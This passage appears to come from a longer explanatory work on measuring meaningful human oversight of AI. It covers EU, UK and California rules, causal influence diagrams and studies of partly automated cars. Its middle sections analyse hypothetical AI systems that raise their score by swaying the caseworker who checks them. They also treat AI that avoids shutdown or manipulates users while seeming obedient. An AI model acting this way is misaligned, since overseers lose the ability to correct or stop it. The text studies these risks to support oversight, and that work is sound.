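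Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Baum and Laux consider this structurally different from Article 22's requirement, because a switch can satisfy Article 14 if the person is prepared and able to intervene. A suitable measure would be how often staff catch wrong output, as in the Allegheny County study. A low override rate needn't count against them if the system is rarely wrong. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm a match. That doesn't show how much influence they have, since both could copy the machine.

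The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI had entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Whoever applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act also lets ministers specify in regulations what counts as meaningful, so they could still set a numerical threshold. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, as insisting that human input be meaningful,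 and complains that too few people have examined what human oversight actually involves. A trial that showed officials the machine's recommendation in randomly chosen cases would provide evidence of how far the machine determines the outcome.

California's rule on automated decision-making technology is the easiest to check. It applies to businesses that make significant decisions about people, such as whether to give them a loan or a job, and those already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Technology falls under the rule if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can show that a person was involved if the reviewer

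- knows how to interpret the output,
- reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and
- has the authority to change the decision.

Training records, access logs and the time that staff spend on each file could serve as evidence for all this, but none of them shows whether staff influence the outcome. A caseworker who never opened a file would rightly fail the legal test, but one who read every file and then copied the recommendation would have a good case for passing, even though he would still change 98% of his decisions in the reversal test.

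For an office that can't run a trial, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that officials record their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation, and give reasons whether they agree or disagree with it. It also recommends auditing a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping. People naturally tend to inspect the overrides instead, but that would miss the difference between the two caseworkers in the benefits office, who differ only in the cases where they agree with the machine.

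The lack of a legally required override rate has one advantage. If a law set a minimum of 5%, the compliant caseworker could meet it by reversing another 30 recommendations at random each month. He would appear to exercise more oversight, but 30 claimants a month would receive decisions based on neither his judgment nor the system's recommendation.

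## An AI that a person may need to stop: causal influence diagrams

All the methods so far take the machine's behaviour as given and measure how much difference the person makes. But developers train many systems to maximise a score, and such a system might score higher by influencing the person who is supposed to check it. An analyst can use a *causal influence diagram* to look for that possibility before the system is in use.

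Decision analysts originally drew influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict what a machine-learning system will do if it pursues its objective well.

### The benefits office as a diagram

The diagram is a graph without loops and has three kinds of node. A *decision node* is a choice made by the agent under study, here the system's recommendation, R. A *utility node* is what that agent tries to maximise, here the system's score, U. All other variables are *structure nodes*. An arrow from a variable into the decision node means that the agent can see that variable when it decides. Any other arrow means that one variable directly affects another.

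The benefits office has five structure nodes:

- E, whether the claimant is entitled to the money
- F, the claim file, which depends on E
- N, the file number
- V, the caseworker's own view, which depends on F
- D, the signed decision, which depends on V and, if the caseworker is the compliant one, on R.

The system takes F and N as inputs, so both have arrows to R. The arrows into U depend on how the office scores the system. With an *accuracy score*, the system gets a point when its recommendation matches the claimant's true entitlement, which an inspector establishes later, so the arrows come from E and R. With an *acceptance score*, the system gets a point when the caseworker signs what it recommended, so the arrows come from D and R.

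The caseworker appears only as part of the system's environment. Multi-agent influence diagrams can represent each party's own decisions and goals. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits these diagrams to Koller and Milch. The tests below cover one decision by one agent.

### Four tests

A variable has *value of information* if the system could raise its expected score by seeing that variable before deciding. To test for this, we add an arrow from the variable to R, hold R and the system's other observations fixed, and check whether the variable can still help predict the score. Holding a variable fixed blocks any chain or common cause that runs through it, but it can create a link between two causes of the same effect. The file number fails because it is connected to the score only through R. The caseworker's view passes under the acceptance score,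 since it affects what he signs, but fails under the accuracy score because it adds no information about the claim beyond what is in the file.

There is a *response incentive* on a variable if, under every optimal policy, some change to the variable would change the system's decision. To test for this, we delete the arrows into R from observations that failed the first test, then look for a path that follows the arrows from the variable to R. Entitlement has such a path through the file, although it is not a direct input to the system. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades from their school and gender. In their imaginary population, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade. Every optimal predictor then responds to race through the school, even though adding race as an input would not improve its predictions.

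A variable has *value of control* if the system could raise its expected score by setting the variable as it liked. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) quotes an older definition of this value as the most a decision maker should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to control the variable. The test is whether a path leads from the variable to U after the same deletions. Value of control can overstate what a system will try to do. Carey, Langlois and colleagues point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) that a chess program would benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation even if it had no way to bring that about.

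An *instrumental control incentive* therefore requires that the system can affect the variable as well as benefit from doing so. For a variable X and an alternative recommendation r, the condition is

E[U_{X_r}] ≠ E[U],

under every optimal policy, given something the system might observe. U_{X_r} is the score if X took the value it would have had under r while the actual recommendation stayed the same. On the graph, there must be a path from R through X to U.

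*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) explains that these tests are "sound" and "complete". Sound means that if a test rules out an incentive, no model with that graph has it. Complete means that if a test doesn't rule out an incentive, at least one model with that graph has it, though the office's own model may not.

### Whether the system gains by influencing the caseworker

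For the compliant caseworker's office, the tests give these results:

| | Accuracy score | Acceptance score |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information: his view (V) | No | Possible |
| Response incentive: his view (V) | No | No |
| Value of control: his view (V) | No | Possible |
| Instrumental control incentive: his view (V) | No | No |
| Instrumental control incentive: his signature (D) | No | Possible |

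Under the acceptance score, the system can benefit from its effect on what he signs. He currently accepts 980 of its 1,000 recommendations. If it recommended approval for everyone, it would score 990, because he would copy 980 of the approvals and independently agree with another 10. Recommending refusal for everyone would also score 990. With the independent caseworker, the same two strategies would score 800 and 200, so to score higher the system would have to predict what she thinks of each file.

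Suppose the system also writes an explanation, and the caseworker reads it before forming a view. This adds an arrow from R to V, and the system may then gain by changing his view as well. Everitt and colleagues describe the same problem in a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for every click. The system may show people emotional content because that makes their later clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system instead for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. That removes the incentive only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked before the recommended posts changed their opinions.

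A system can still influence a person after its incentive to do so is removed. Under the accuracy score, the compliant caseworker still copies 980 recommendations, but his copying them doesn't raise the system's score. Carey's thesis introduces *impact incentives* to cover such influence, which is a side effect of pursuing the score.

### The shutdown problem

The second row of the table covers influence in the other direction, from the person to the machine. The system doesn't respond to the caseworker's view under either score. When a person may need to stop a system, we want it to respond to that person's request, but a system that scores higher by continuing has an incentive to prevent the request or ignore it.

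Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, model this as a *shutdown problem*, in which influence can run along the path

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U.

D₁ is what the AI does before the person decides whether to stop it. H here is the person's request, not entropy, and H = 0 means "shut down". D₂ is the AI's response. S = 0 means that the AI and any other agents it has created have shut down. U is now the person's utility instead of the AI's score, and U = 0 is neutral.

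D₂ and S are separate because an AI that tries to obey may still fail to stop, for instance if it has handed its work to other agents. The model also allows the person to behave in any way, whereas an earlier model, the off-switch game, assumed that people choose more or less rationally.

Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the person asks the AI to shut down, it does so, even in situations where the person wouldn't normally ask.
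- **Vigilance:** the person requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the AI continue has a lower expected utility than stopping it. The AI's policy must ensure that this is always the case.
- **Caution:** E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. On average, stopping the AI leaves the person no worse off than neutral.

Obedience alone isn't enough, because a person who has been deceived by the AI or isn't paying attention may never ask it to stop. Even obedience and vigilance together can leave the person with negative expected utility. Suppose the benefits system now issues decisions by itself, and letting it run for another month has an expected utility of −5 for the caseworker. If stopping it has a utility of 0, a vigilant caseworker stops it. But if it holds the only usable copy of the payment records, and stopping it has a utility of −20, he is right to let it run. Caution rules out this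 case, in which the system has obeyed every request and deceived nobody, but the caseworker still ends up at −5.

With all three conditions, the person's expected utility can't be negative. Whenever stopping would be better, a vigilant person asks for it and an obedient AI stops, so

E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

The first inequality comes from obedience and vigilance, and the second from caution. The guarantee holds on average, so a person can still be unlucky in a particular case.

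*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes shutdown instructability as a stronger requirement than its own definition of not resisting shutdown, which allows an AI to resist for a while, or improperly influence the decision to stop it, as long as it shuts down later.

### Getting the right result without control

An AI might also stop when it should, without being told to. Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown aligned* if the AI shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for the person, given the information the person has. Together with caution, shutdown alignment also guarantees non-negative expected utility, and it doesn't require constant supervision.

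Shutdown alignment does not guarantee that the person is in control. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what would be good for them, then does the opposite of what they ask. The chatbot stops exactly when it should, so it is shutdown aligned. But if the user's values changed and they simply wanted the chatbot to obey, they would get an expected utility of −1 from it, compared with 0 if it shut down.

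To capture this difference, Carey and Everitt formalise *non-obstruction*, which Alexander Turner proposed in 2020. They change the person's utility function, adjust the person's behaviour to match, and check whether the person does at least as well with the AI as they would if it shut down. The AI is non-obstructive if this holds for every change on a given list. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all changes that leave the person's vigilance intact. Non-obstruction doesn't require caution, so an AI that has made itself indispensable can still be non-obstructive.

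Under some conditions, an AI can be shutdown aligned only by making sure the person is vigilant and obeying the requests they actually make. This holds when the AI is cautious, is uncertain about the person's values, and can reliably shut down but doesn't always do so.

### Influence that the conditions allow

The conditions rule out threats, deception and withholding information as ways to avoid shutdown, but not every kind of manipulation. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a shutdown-instructable AI could still influence a person's mood, preferences or instructions about other matters, as long as it also does enough good that letting it continue is worthwhile overall. It could even manipulate a person into being vigilant.

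This makes shutdown instructability narrower than *corrigibility*, which Soares and colleagues defined in 2015 and which rules out any attempt by an AI to manipulate or deceive its programmers. But shutdown instructability is easier to test, because it depends on what the AI does and what follows, so testers don't have to establish what the AI intended.

Removing the incentive to influence the request isn't enough either. Under one proposal, *utility indifference*, the AI receives a compensating reward if someone tells it to shut down, so it gains nothing by encouraging or preventing the request. Such an AI has no instrumental control incentive on the request, but it also has no reason to keep the person properly informed, and it may create other agents that don't stop. The graphical test would show no problem with the AI's effect on the request, even though the person might not be vigilant.

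Another proposal has the AI learn what the person wants by watching what they do. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) objects that this approach models only the AI's uncertainty about the person. The AI may also have information the person lacks, such as how good its own proposal is. This makes vigilance harder, because a caseworker who can't tell a well-founded recommendation from a guess has to stop the system more often to be safe.

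### From a graph to a number

The graph can rule out influence, but it can't show how large any remaining influence is. Everitt and colleagues say that their results don't help to compare the strength of different incentives. The same limitation applies to the person's influence on the outcome.

Suppose the independent caseworker starts to follow the recommendation on 20 claims whose files have missing pages, and the system recommends refusing 4 of them. D now depends on both V and R in her office, as it does in the compliant caseworker's, so the two diagrams are identical. To measure how much each caseworker's view matters, we set V to "refuse" on every claim, then to "approve" on every claim, and count the refusals among 1,000 claims:

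| | V set to "refuse" | V set to "approve" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly independent caseworker | 984 | 4 | 98 percentage points |
| Compliant caseworker | 210 | 190 | 2 percentage points |

These figures come from the equations for D, which the graph doesn't contain. They also depend on which effect we measure. If the compliant caseworker's 20 overrides correct all of the system's mistakes, his view changes few outcomes but prevents every error.

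Value of information and value of control are both measured in points of the AI's score. Carey gives the example of a player who earns one point for guessing how a fair coin has landed. Seeing the coin before guessing is worth half a point, and so is being able to set it. In the benefits office with the acceptance score, controlling the view of a fully independent caseworker would be worth at most 0.02 points per claim, because she already accepts 980 of 1,000 recommendations. Controlling the view of a compliant caseworker would be worth at most 0.01, because recommending approval for everyone already earns 990 points. The two figures are close even though the independent caseworker's view decides every claim and the compliant caseworker's view decides only 20.

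Shutdown instructability depends on obedience and vigilance, which are both probabilities, so an inspector could report that a caseworker is vigilant 99% of the time. That percentage means little unless we also know how much harm the lapses do. Carey and Everitt prove that if vigilance can fail at all, there is some utility function under which the person would be better off shutting the AI down. For example, if the AI does 1 unit of good in 99 cases out of 100, a lapse that does 100 units of harm in the remaining case makes the average negative.

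A system is also shutdown instructable only in relation to a particular person, so a developer can't establish this property from the software alone. The same is true of material influence under the AI Act.

### Who draws the diagram

Everitt and colleagues note that an analyst must already know which variables affect which. They think this is less of a problem than usual because many of the diagram's arrows follow from how developers designed the system and its objective. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls their analysis descriptive because it identifies a system's incentives from a graph that somebody else supplied.

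A missing arrow can give false reassurance. Under the accuracy score, the diagram shows no incentive to influence the caseworker because an inspector independently establishes who was entitled. But suppose the inspector sees the signed decision and tends to confirm it. A path then runs from the recommendation through the signature and the inspector's finding to the score, and the system could earn points because the caseworker copied its recommendation. A developer who knows the software but not the inspector's habits would leave this path out. An analyst could draw every arrow that might exist, but then the tests would rule out very little.

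The tests also assume an optimal policy. A real system may be too limited to exploit an incentive, or it may influence people because of habits it learned in training, even when doing so doesn't improve its score.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI systems erodes the mental abilities people need for reliable oversight. If so, a caseworker who is vigilant in the first month might not be by the twelfth, even if the system never tries to weaken his vigilance. The definition would still count this as a failure, because it requires the policy to ensure vigilance.

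It is less clear what to do if the AI changes the person's goals. Suppose that after a year of working with the system, the caseworker cares more about speed than about wrongful refusals. He counts as vigilant by his new goals, which give him no reason to stop a fast but careless system, even though by his old goals he should have stopped it months ago. Non-obstruction doesn't resolve this, because it treats a change of values as imposed from outside and doesn't account for whether the AI caused it.

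The caseworker might change his goals for good reasons after he meets the system. For example, he might learn from its figures that delays are leaving people without rent money. If an analyst still judged everything by the caseworker's old goals, letting the faster system run would count as a lapse in vigilance.

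## A partly automated car: the criteria of meaningful human control

In most partly automated cars now on sale, the software steers, brakes and accelerates, while the driver must watch the road and remains responsible for the drive (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*). On a quiet motorway the driver may go an hour without intervening. A group of philosophers and engineers, many of them at Delft University of Technology, think that people can still control such a car in the sense that matters for responsibility. They call this *meaningful human control*. It depends on whether the car behaves as people's reasons require and whether somebody understood what it would do.

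### A phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Critics of these weapons feared that robots would fail to distinguish civilians from combatants, and that nobody would be answerable for the resulting crimes. Some also thought it wrong for any machine, however accurate, to decide who dies. Article 36 wanted people to remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and therefore morally responsible for them.

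Governments have found it easier to support meaningful human control than to agree on what it means. US policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) explains that the United States avoids the word "control" because it could imply that a weapon needs constant human input.

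Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out to give the phrase a definite content. They started from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. Applied to a system of people and machines, this gives two necessary conditions:

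- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** What the system does can always be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. In later versions, that person must have a proper moral and technical understanding of the system.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject human presence as a test of meaningful control, since a person who just presses a button whenever a light comes on is present but lacks such control. They also doubt that a substantial causal contribution is enough. A driver may be able to turn the wheel at any time without knowing what the car can't detect.

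### Control while nobody acts

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity changes.

Suppose a car moves out to give a cyclist more room while its driver is looking at the scenery. Without the cyclist it would have stayed in its lane, so it responds to a reason that the driver, the manufacturer and the cyclist all share. If the driver had preferred to pass closer but had not taken the wheel, the car would have done the same. The car therefore tracked the right reason even though the driver's judgment had no influence on the manoeuvre.

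Both ideas fit into a causal model, but they require us to intervene on different variables. We measure the driver's influence by setting the driver's choice and seeing what the car does, whereas for tracking we set the reason, for example by removing the cyclist. The path from the reason to the car's behaviour may run entirely through software that an engineer wrote years earlier.

That engineer certainly influenced the outcome, but tracking is more than distant causal influence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a fatal crash in 2016 that shows the difference. A car in autonomous mode classified a large white truck as a piece of the sky, and the driver died. The engineers' work influenced that outcome as much as it influences a successful stop. But the car failed the tracking condition because it didn't respond to the reason everybody had for braking.

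Tracking also requires a decision about whose reasons count. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio work out the tracking condition for cars that switch between human and automated driving, and connect it with a model of the driving task from traffic psychology. On their account, the relevant reasons run from moral (respecting the rules) through strategic (getting home) and tactical (overtaking) down to operational (steering). These reasons can conflict. If a driver is late and the car keeps to the speed limit, the car tracks the legislator's reasons over the driver's, so its tracking score will depend on whose reasons the analyst counts.

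### Four properties

Engineers can't build "responsiveness to moral reasons" from that description alone, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four more practical properties:

1. The system has an explicit *moral operational design domain*, a description of the situations in which it can operate and those in which it ought to. A hammer can injure a person, but it ought to hit only nails.
2. People and the AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities. If the driver thinks the car is steering while the car has handed over to the driver, nobody is steering.
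3. The people involved have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.
4. Explicit links connect the AI's actions to people who know that they are responsible. The *forward link* is a person's awareness of this responsibility when making a decision. The *backward link* allows an investigator to start from a consequence and find the human decisions behind it.

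Ability, authority and responsibility have no common unit, so the third property can't simply be calculated. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that assessing the first property takes deliberation about the particular context and isn't a yes-or-no check. They also admit that the links in the fourth may be a stricter requirement than the original tracing condition. The properties are more useful for finding faults than for measuring control. If a car alerts its driver only at the last second, for example, the driver has authority but lacks the ability to use it.

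### What Tesla drivers said

Researchers who wanted numbers began with drivers' own accounts. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, used interviews with 99 people who had driven with a trial version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software. A program searched the transcripts for places where a word for a driving task, such as "brake", came shortly before or after a word for safety or trust. The researchers then judged whether the car had done what the driver had reason to want. Added up over accelerating, braking, lane changing and lane keeping, their counts are:

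| Driver's feeling | Car tracked the driver's reasons | Car didn't track them |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Some of this agreement comes from the method, because the researchers took both the driver's feeling and the car's performance from the same few sentences. Drivers who felt unsafe will usually have been describing something they didn't want the car to do.

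The 13 exceptions are more informative. One driver felt safe despite sudden braking because he kept a foot on the accelerator and could override the car at once. His ability to intervene made up for the car's failure to track his reasons. Another driver admired how the car moved into a lane that didn't look faster but proved faster ten seconds later. The researchers counted this as a failure to track the driver's reasons, which is right only if the relevant reason was the driver's preference about lanes rather than the wish to arrive sooner.

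### Two ways to share a steering wheel

George and colleagues compared what drivers felt with what they did. They put 24 people aged 23 to 36, recruited around Delft University, in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The car drove at a fixed 50 km/h along a country road and had to overtake slower traffic while other vehicles approached. On every automated run, the car also steered at a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent the collision.

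Each participant drove four runs in each of two modes. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the software both constantly applied force to the wheel. In *traded control*, the software gave up the wheel when the driver pushed hard enough, and began to take it back once the driver eased off for a second. After every run, the participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, five of which came from properties 2 to 4. They included having sufficient control, feeling that the car understood them, and feeling responsible.

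| Behaviour | Shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction to the car's failure | Faster, by 1.33 standard deviations |
| Takeovers | More, by 1.37 standard deviations |
| Strongest force on the wheel | Lower, by 0.57 standard deviations |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer, by 0.35 standard deviations |
| Opposing forces, steering reversals, jerkiness, departure from the software's path | No significant difference |

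Shared control seems to have kept people more engaged, but the first two rows need some caution because the researchers had to define a reaction and a takeover differently in each mode. In shared control, a takeover was any moment when the driver and the software began to push against each other, which happens more easily than a push that switches the software off.

The link between behaviour and feeling was much weaker. The researchers predicted 15 relationships and confirmed one, that drivers felt less understood the more they and the software pushed against each other. People who reacted later to the failure reported *more* control, a statistically significant result but the opposite of what was predicted. With 15 tests at the usual 5% level, one such result could easily be chance.

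The best indicator of human causal influence in this experiment is how far the car departed from the path its software was following, since only the driver could move it off that path. Drivers who changed the path more did not feel more responsible. An exploratory analysis suggested that these drivers felt slightly less in control, perhaps because they had been correcting a car that kept going the wrong way. Responsibility ratings were fairly high in both modes, and George and colleagues think that telling participants beforehand that they were responsible was enough to produce the high ratings.

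People can also feel understood by a car that tracks nothing about them. The software followed a prerecorded path and never adapted to anyone, yet people felt better understood when it resisted their steering less. A manufacturer could therefore raise its scores by making the wheel easier to turn. George and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may feel in control when they have little ability to affect the outcome. They present the study as a trial of the method, with a small and uniform group of participants.

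### Changing the reasons instead of asking the driver

A direct test of tracking would change the reasons and see whether the car's behavior changes too. In a car with separate modules for perception and planning, engineers can list the relevant people and their reasons, and select the path that best reflects those reasons. That isn't possible with a model that goes straight from a camera image to a decision. Such a model may also give an explanation that cites reasons that played no part in its decision.

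Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, therefore tested such models from the outside. They used a case based on a real Tesla drive, in which a car is stuck behind a cyclist on a road whose double solid line forbids overtaking. Most experts in an earlier study had recommended overtaking anyway. The researchers gave three OpenAI models, all older than the best available at the time, a picture and description of the scene with the opposite lane empty. In some conditions they added 13 kinds of human reason, including legality, efficiency, comfort and fairness, with the avoidance of physical harm always first. They ran each condition 30 times and counted how often the model chose to overtake:

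| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons, with or without prescribed reasoning steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, think step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, compare both options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

This resembles the reversal test at the benefits office, but with changes to the reasons instead of the recommendations. The added text clearly changed the decisions of the two larger models. But the researchers always added all 13 reasons together, so the models may have responded just to the overall message that the law is one consideration among several. To find out whether a model responds to the cyclist's comfort, one would have to remove or reverse that reason alone.

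A second experiment came closer to this by varying the situation. GPT-4.1 made 3,600 decisions with an oncoming vehicle in view, under 120 combinations of circumstances. A statistical model fitted to these decisions gives a 12.4% chance of overtaking when a collision with the oncoming vehicle would be 1.7 seconds away. The chance rises to 74.3% when that gap is 8.5 seconds, as it should for a system that tracks safety. With the gap at 1.7 seconds, the chance rises to 34.9% if another vehicle is waiting behind, but falls to 5.6% if the passenger is in a hurry. The time the car has spent behind the cyclist makes no significant difference, even though being followed for a long time makes cyclists uncomfortable.

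The largest problem was that the model's decisions depended on the length limit for its explanation, which isn't a reason for or against overtaking. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to explain itself in a few sentences, the chance of overtaking dropped from 12.4% to 0.2%. In an earlier check in which the model compared both options, the same limit raised overtaking from 77% to 97% on an empty road and cut it from 93% to 0% with a vehicle approaching. In Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' analogy, this is like a thermometer whose mercury moves with the humidity. Without the limit, the model also overtook more often with a vehicle approaching than on an empty road, which is hard to explain as concern for safety.

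None of these tests involved a person driving. They measure whether a decision depends on stated human reasons, so a model could pass even if no person could stop it.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person instead of the machine. They argue that somebody who oversees an AI system is effective at reducing risks if and only if they have

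- *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects,
- *epistemic access*, enough knowledge to see when to act and what to do,
- *self-control*, the ability to decide on any available course of action and carry it out, and
- *fitting intentions*, which here means wanting to reduce the risk.

The first three together are enough for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Requiring causal power rules out what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work. But causal power is a capacity, so a driver who never touches the wheel can have as much of it as one who corrects the car every minute. Self-control depends partly on the job. An overseer lacks it if watching a fleet of automated cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

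People's sense of responsibility appears to depend on some of these conditions. In an experiment with a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) build on Sterz and colleagues' account and warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which requires data on outcomes as well as on the overseer.

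### The two caseworkers

The conditions give these verdicts for the benefits office:

| Condition | Independent caseworker | Compliant caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Met for the reasons she considers | Met mainly for the reasons the system considers |
| Tracing | Met by her | Met only if a designer or manager understands the system |
| Causal power | Met | Met |
| Epistemic access | Met if she reads the files competently | Not met if he can't spot a wrong recommendation |
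| Self-control | Met | Not met if he feels unable to disagree |
| Fitting intentions | Met if she wants correct decisions | Not met if he only wants to clear his desk |

Tracking doesn't distinguish the two offices on last month's claims, because they made the same 1,000 decisions and so responded equally well to the claimants' circumstances. Their decisions would differ over a reason that the system ignores. Suppose the rules excuse a late form if the claimant was in hospital, but the system doesn't read hospital letters. The independent caseworker approves the claim, while the compliant one will usually copy the system's refusal.

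Both have causal power, since either could sign a different decision on any claim. The reversal test shows that the compliant caseworker must fail at least one of the last three conditions, because someone who met them all would not sign hundreds of plainly wrong decisions. The test can't show which condition fails, and the office would need to find out, because more time per file would help a caseworker who can't spot errors but not one who is afraid to contradict the system.

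The first of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' four properties mainly concerns how the office defines the system's proper use, and needn't differ between the caseworkers. The second concerns a caseworker's picture of the system, and the compliant caseworker's is wrong if he thinks the system reads everything in the file. The third fits him closely, because their example is a manager who has the final say over hiring but merely signs off on an AI's recommendations, and so has authority without the ability to exercise it. For the fourth, an investigator would find the compliant caseworker's signature on every refusal, but would also have to identify whoever decided that the office could rely on the system.

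### Whether such policies mislead

Douer and Meyer assume that meaningful human control requires people to have some causal responsibility for the outcome, and they propose measuring it with their responsibility share. They expect that weapons will soon outperform people at tasks such as estimating the risk to civilians. The operator's share would then be very small, so Douer and Meyer call simple demands to keep a human in the loop misleading and even futile.

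Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept much of this, since they also deny that a person in the loop is enough. But they could reject the premise. If a weapon reliably holds fire when civilians are present, it responds to the reasons supplied by its commanders and the laws of war, even if an operator adds nothing. Humans can then have control even if the operator's share is small, provided that someone understands the weapon and can answer for its use.

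The two measures can move in opposite directions. If a classifier weighs errors very differently from its operator, it tracks the operator's reasons badly, but the operator's share rises because the operator has to keep overruling it.

This reply doesn't support every policy. Some legal scholars insist that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, but a weapon can track the relevant reasons without such a decision. The reply also depends on evidence that the weapon responds to those reasons. GPT-4.1's decisions about a cyclist changed with the permitted length of its explanation, and a weapon with a similar flaw might pass every test its designers thought to run.

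## Traffic and simulated assistants: counting the options left to people

When a delivery robot cuts across a pavement, a pedestrian who could have walked on at any speed may have to slow down. The pedestrian still decides how to move, but has fewer safe options. Most of the measures so far assess what depended on a person's choice. Researchers can also count the choices a person still has and the choices somebody else has taken away.

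### Safe moves on a grid

George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, propose such a count for traffic. *Feasible action-space reduction* (FeAR) is the relative loss of one agent's safe options caused by another agent's action. An agent can be a person or a machine, and the formula treats both alike. The score of agent i for its effect on agent j is

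FeAR = (n_ref − n) / n_ref.

Here n is the number of moves j can make without a collision, given what the others actually do, and n_ref is what that number would be if i took a *reference action* instead. George and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator in case n_ref is 0, and clip the result to between −1 and 1.

Suppose a pedestrian would have five safe moves if the robot waited, but only four if it crossed. Crossing would give the robot a score of (5 − 4)/5 = 0.2. If it backed away and left the pedestrian six safe moves, it would score −0.2. Positive scores count as assertive and negative ones as courteous, and a score of 1 means that the robot's action leaves the pedestrian no safe move. Clipping affects only large gains, such as when an agent raises another's options from one to four, which would otherwise score −3.

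The formula needs a reference action because nobody on a road can refrain from acting. Even when a driver does nothing, the car is still standing or rolling somewhere. George and colleagues use the action prescribed by the norms of the situation, which they call the *move de rigueur*. An agent that takes this action scores 0 by definition.

They tested the measure on a grid where each agent can stay put or move up to four cells in one of four directions. In one case, two agents in a lane each move one cell towards the other. The left agent cuts the right one's safe moves from six to five and scores 0.17. The right agent cuts the left one's safe moves from four to three and scores 0.25. The right agent scores higher because the left one had fewer safe moves to begin with.

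These scores assume the norm is for both agents to stay put. If the norm is to move one cell to the right, the left agent's step scores 0. If the norm is two cells, the same step scores −0.25, because moving two cells would have left the other agent four safe moves instead of five. Whether an action counts as assertive or courteous can therefore depend on the choice of norm.

Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, FeAR doesn't concern a particular outcome. In another case, one agent approaches an intersection with a second close behind it and a third crossing in front. The second agent scores 0.7 for its effect on the first, and the third scores 0.6. These scores are the same whether the first agent hits one of the others or neither. If the third agent stays put, the second agent's score falls to 0.4, although its action hasn't changed.

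The calculation treats all of an agent's moves as equally likely and ignores what happened earlier, so a driver who has spent a minute boxing in a cyclist gets no extra responsibility for having done so. The computation required also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### From cells to accelerations

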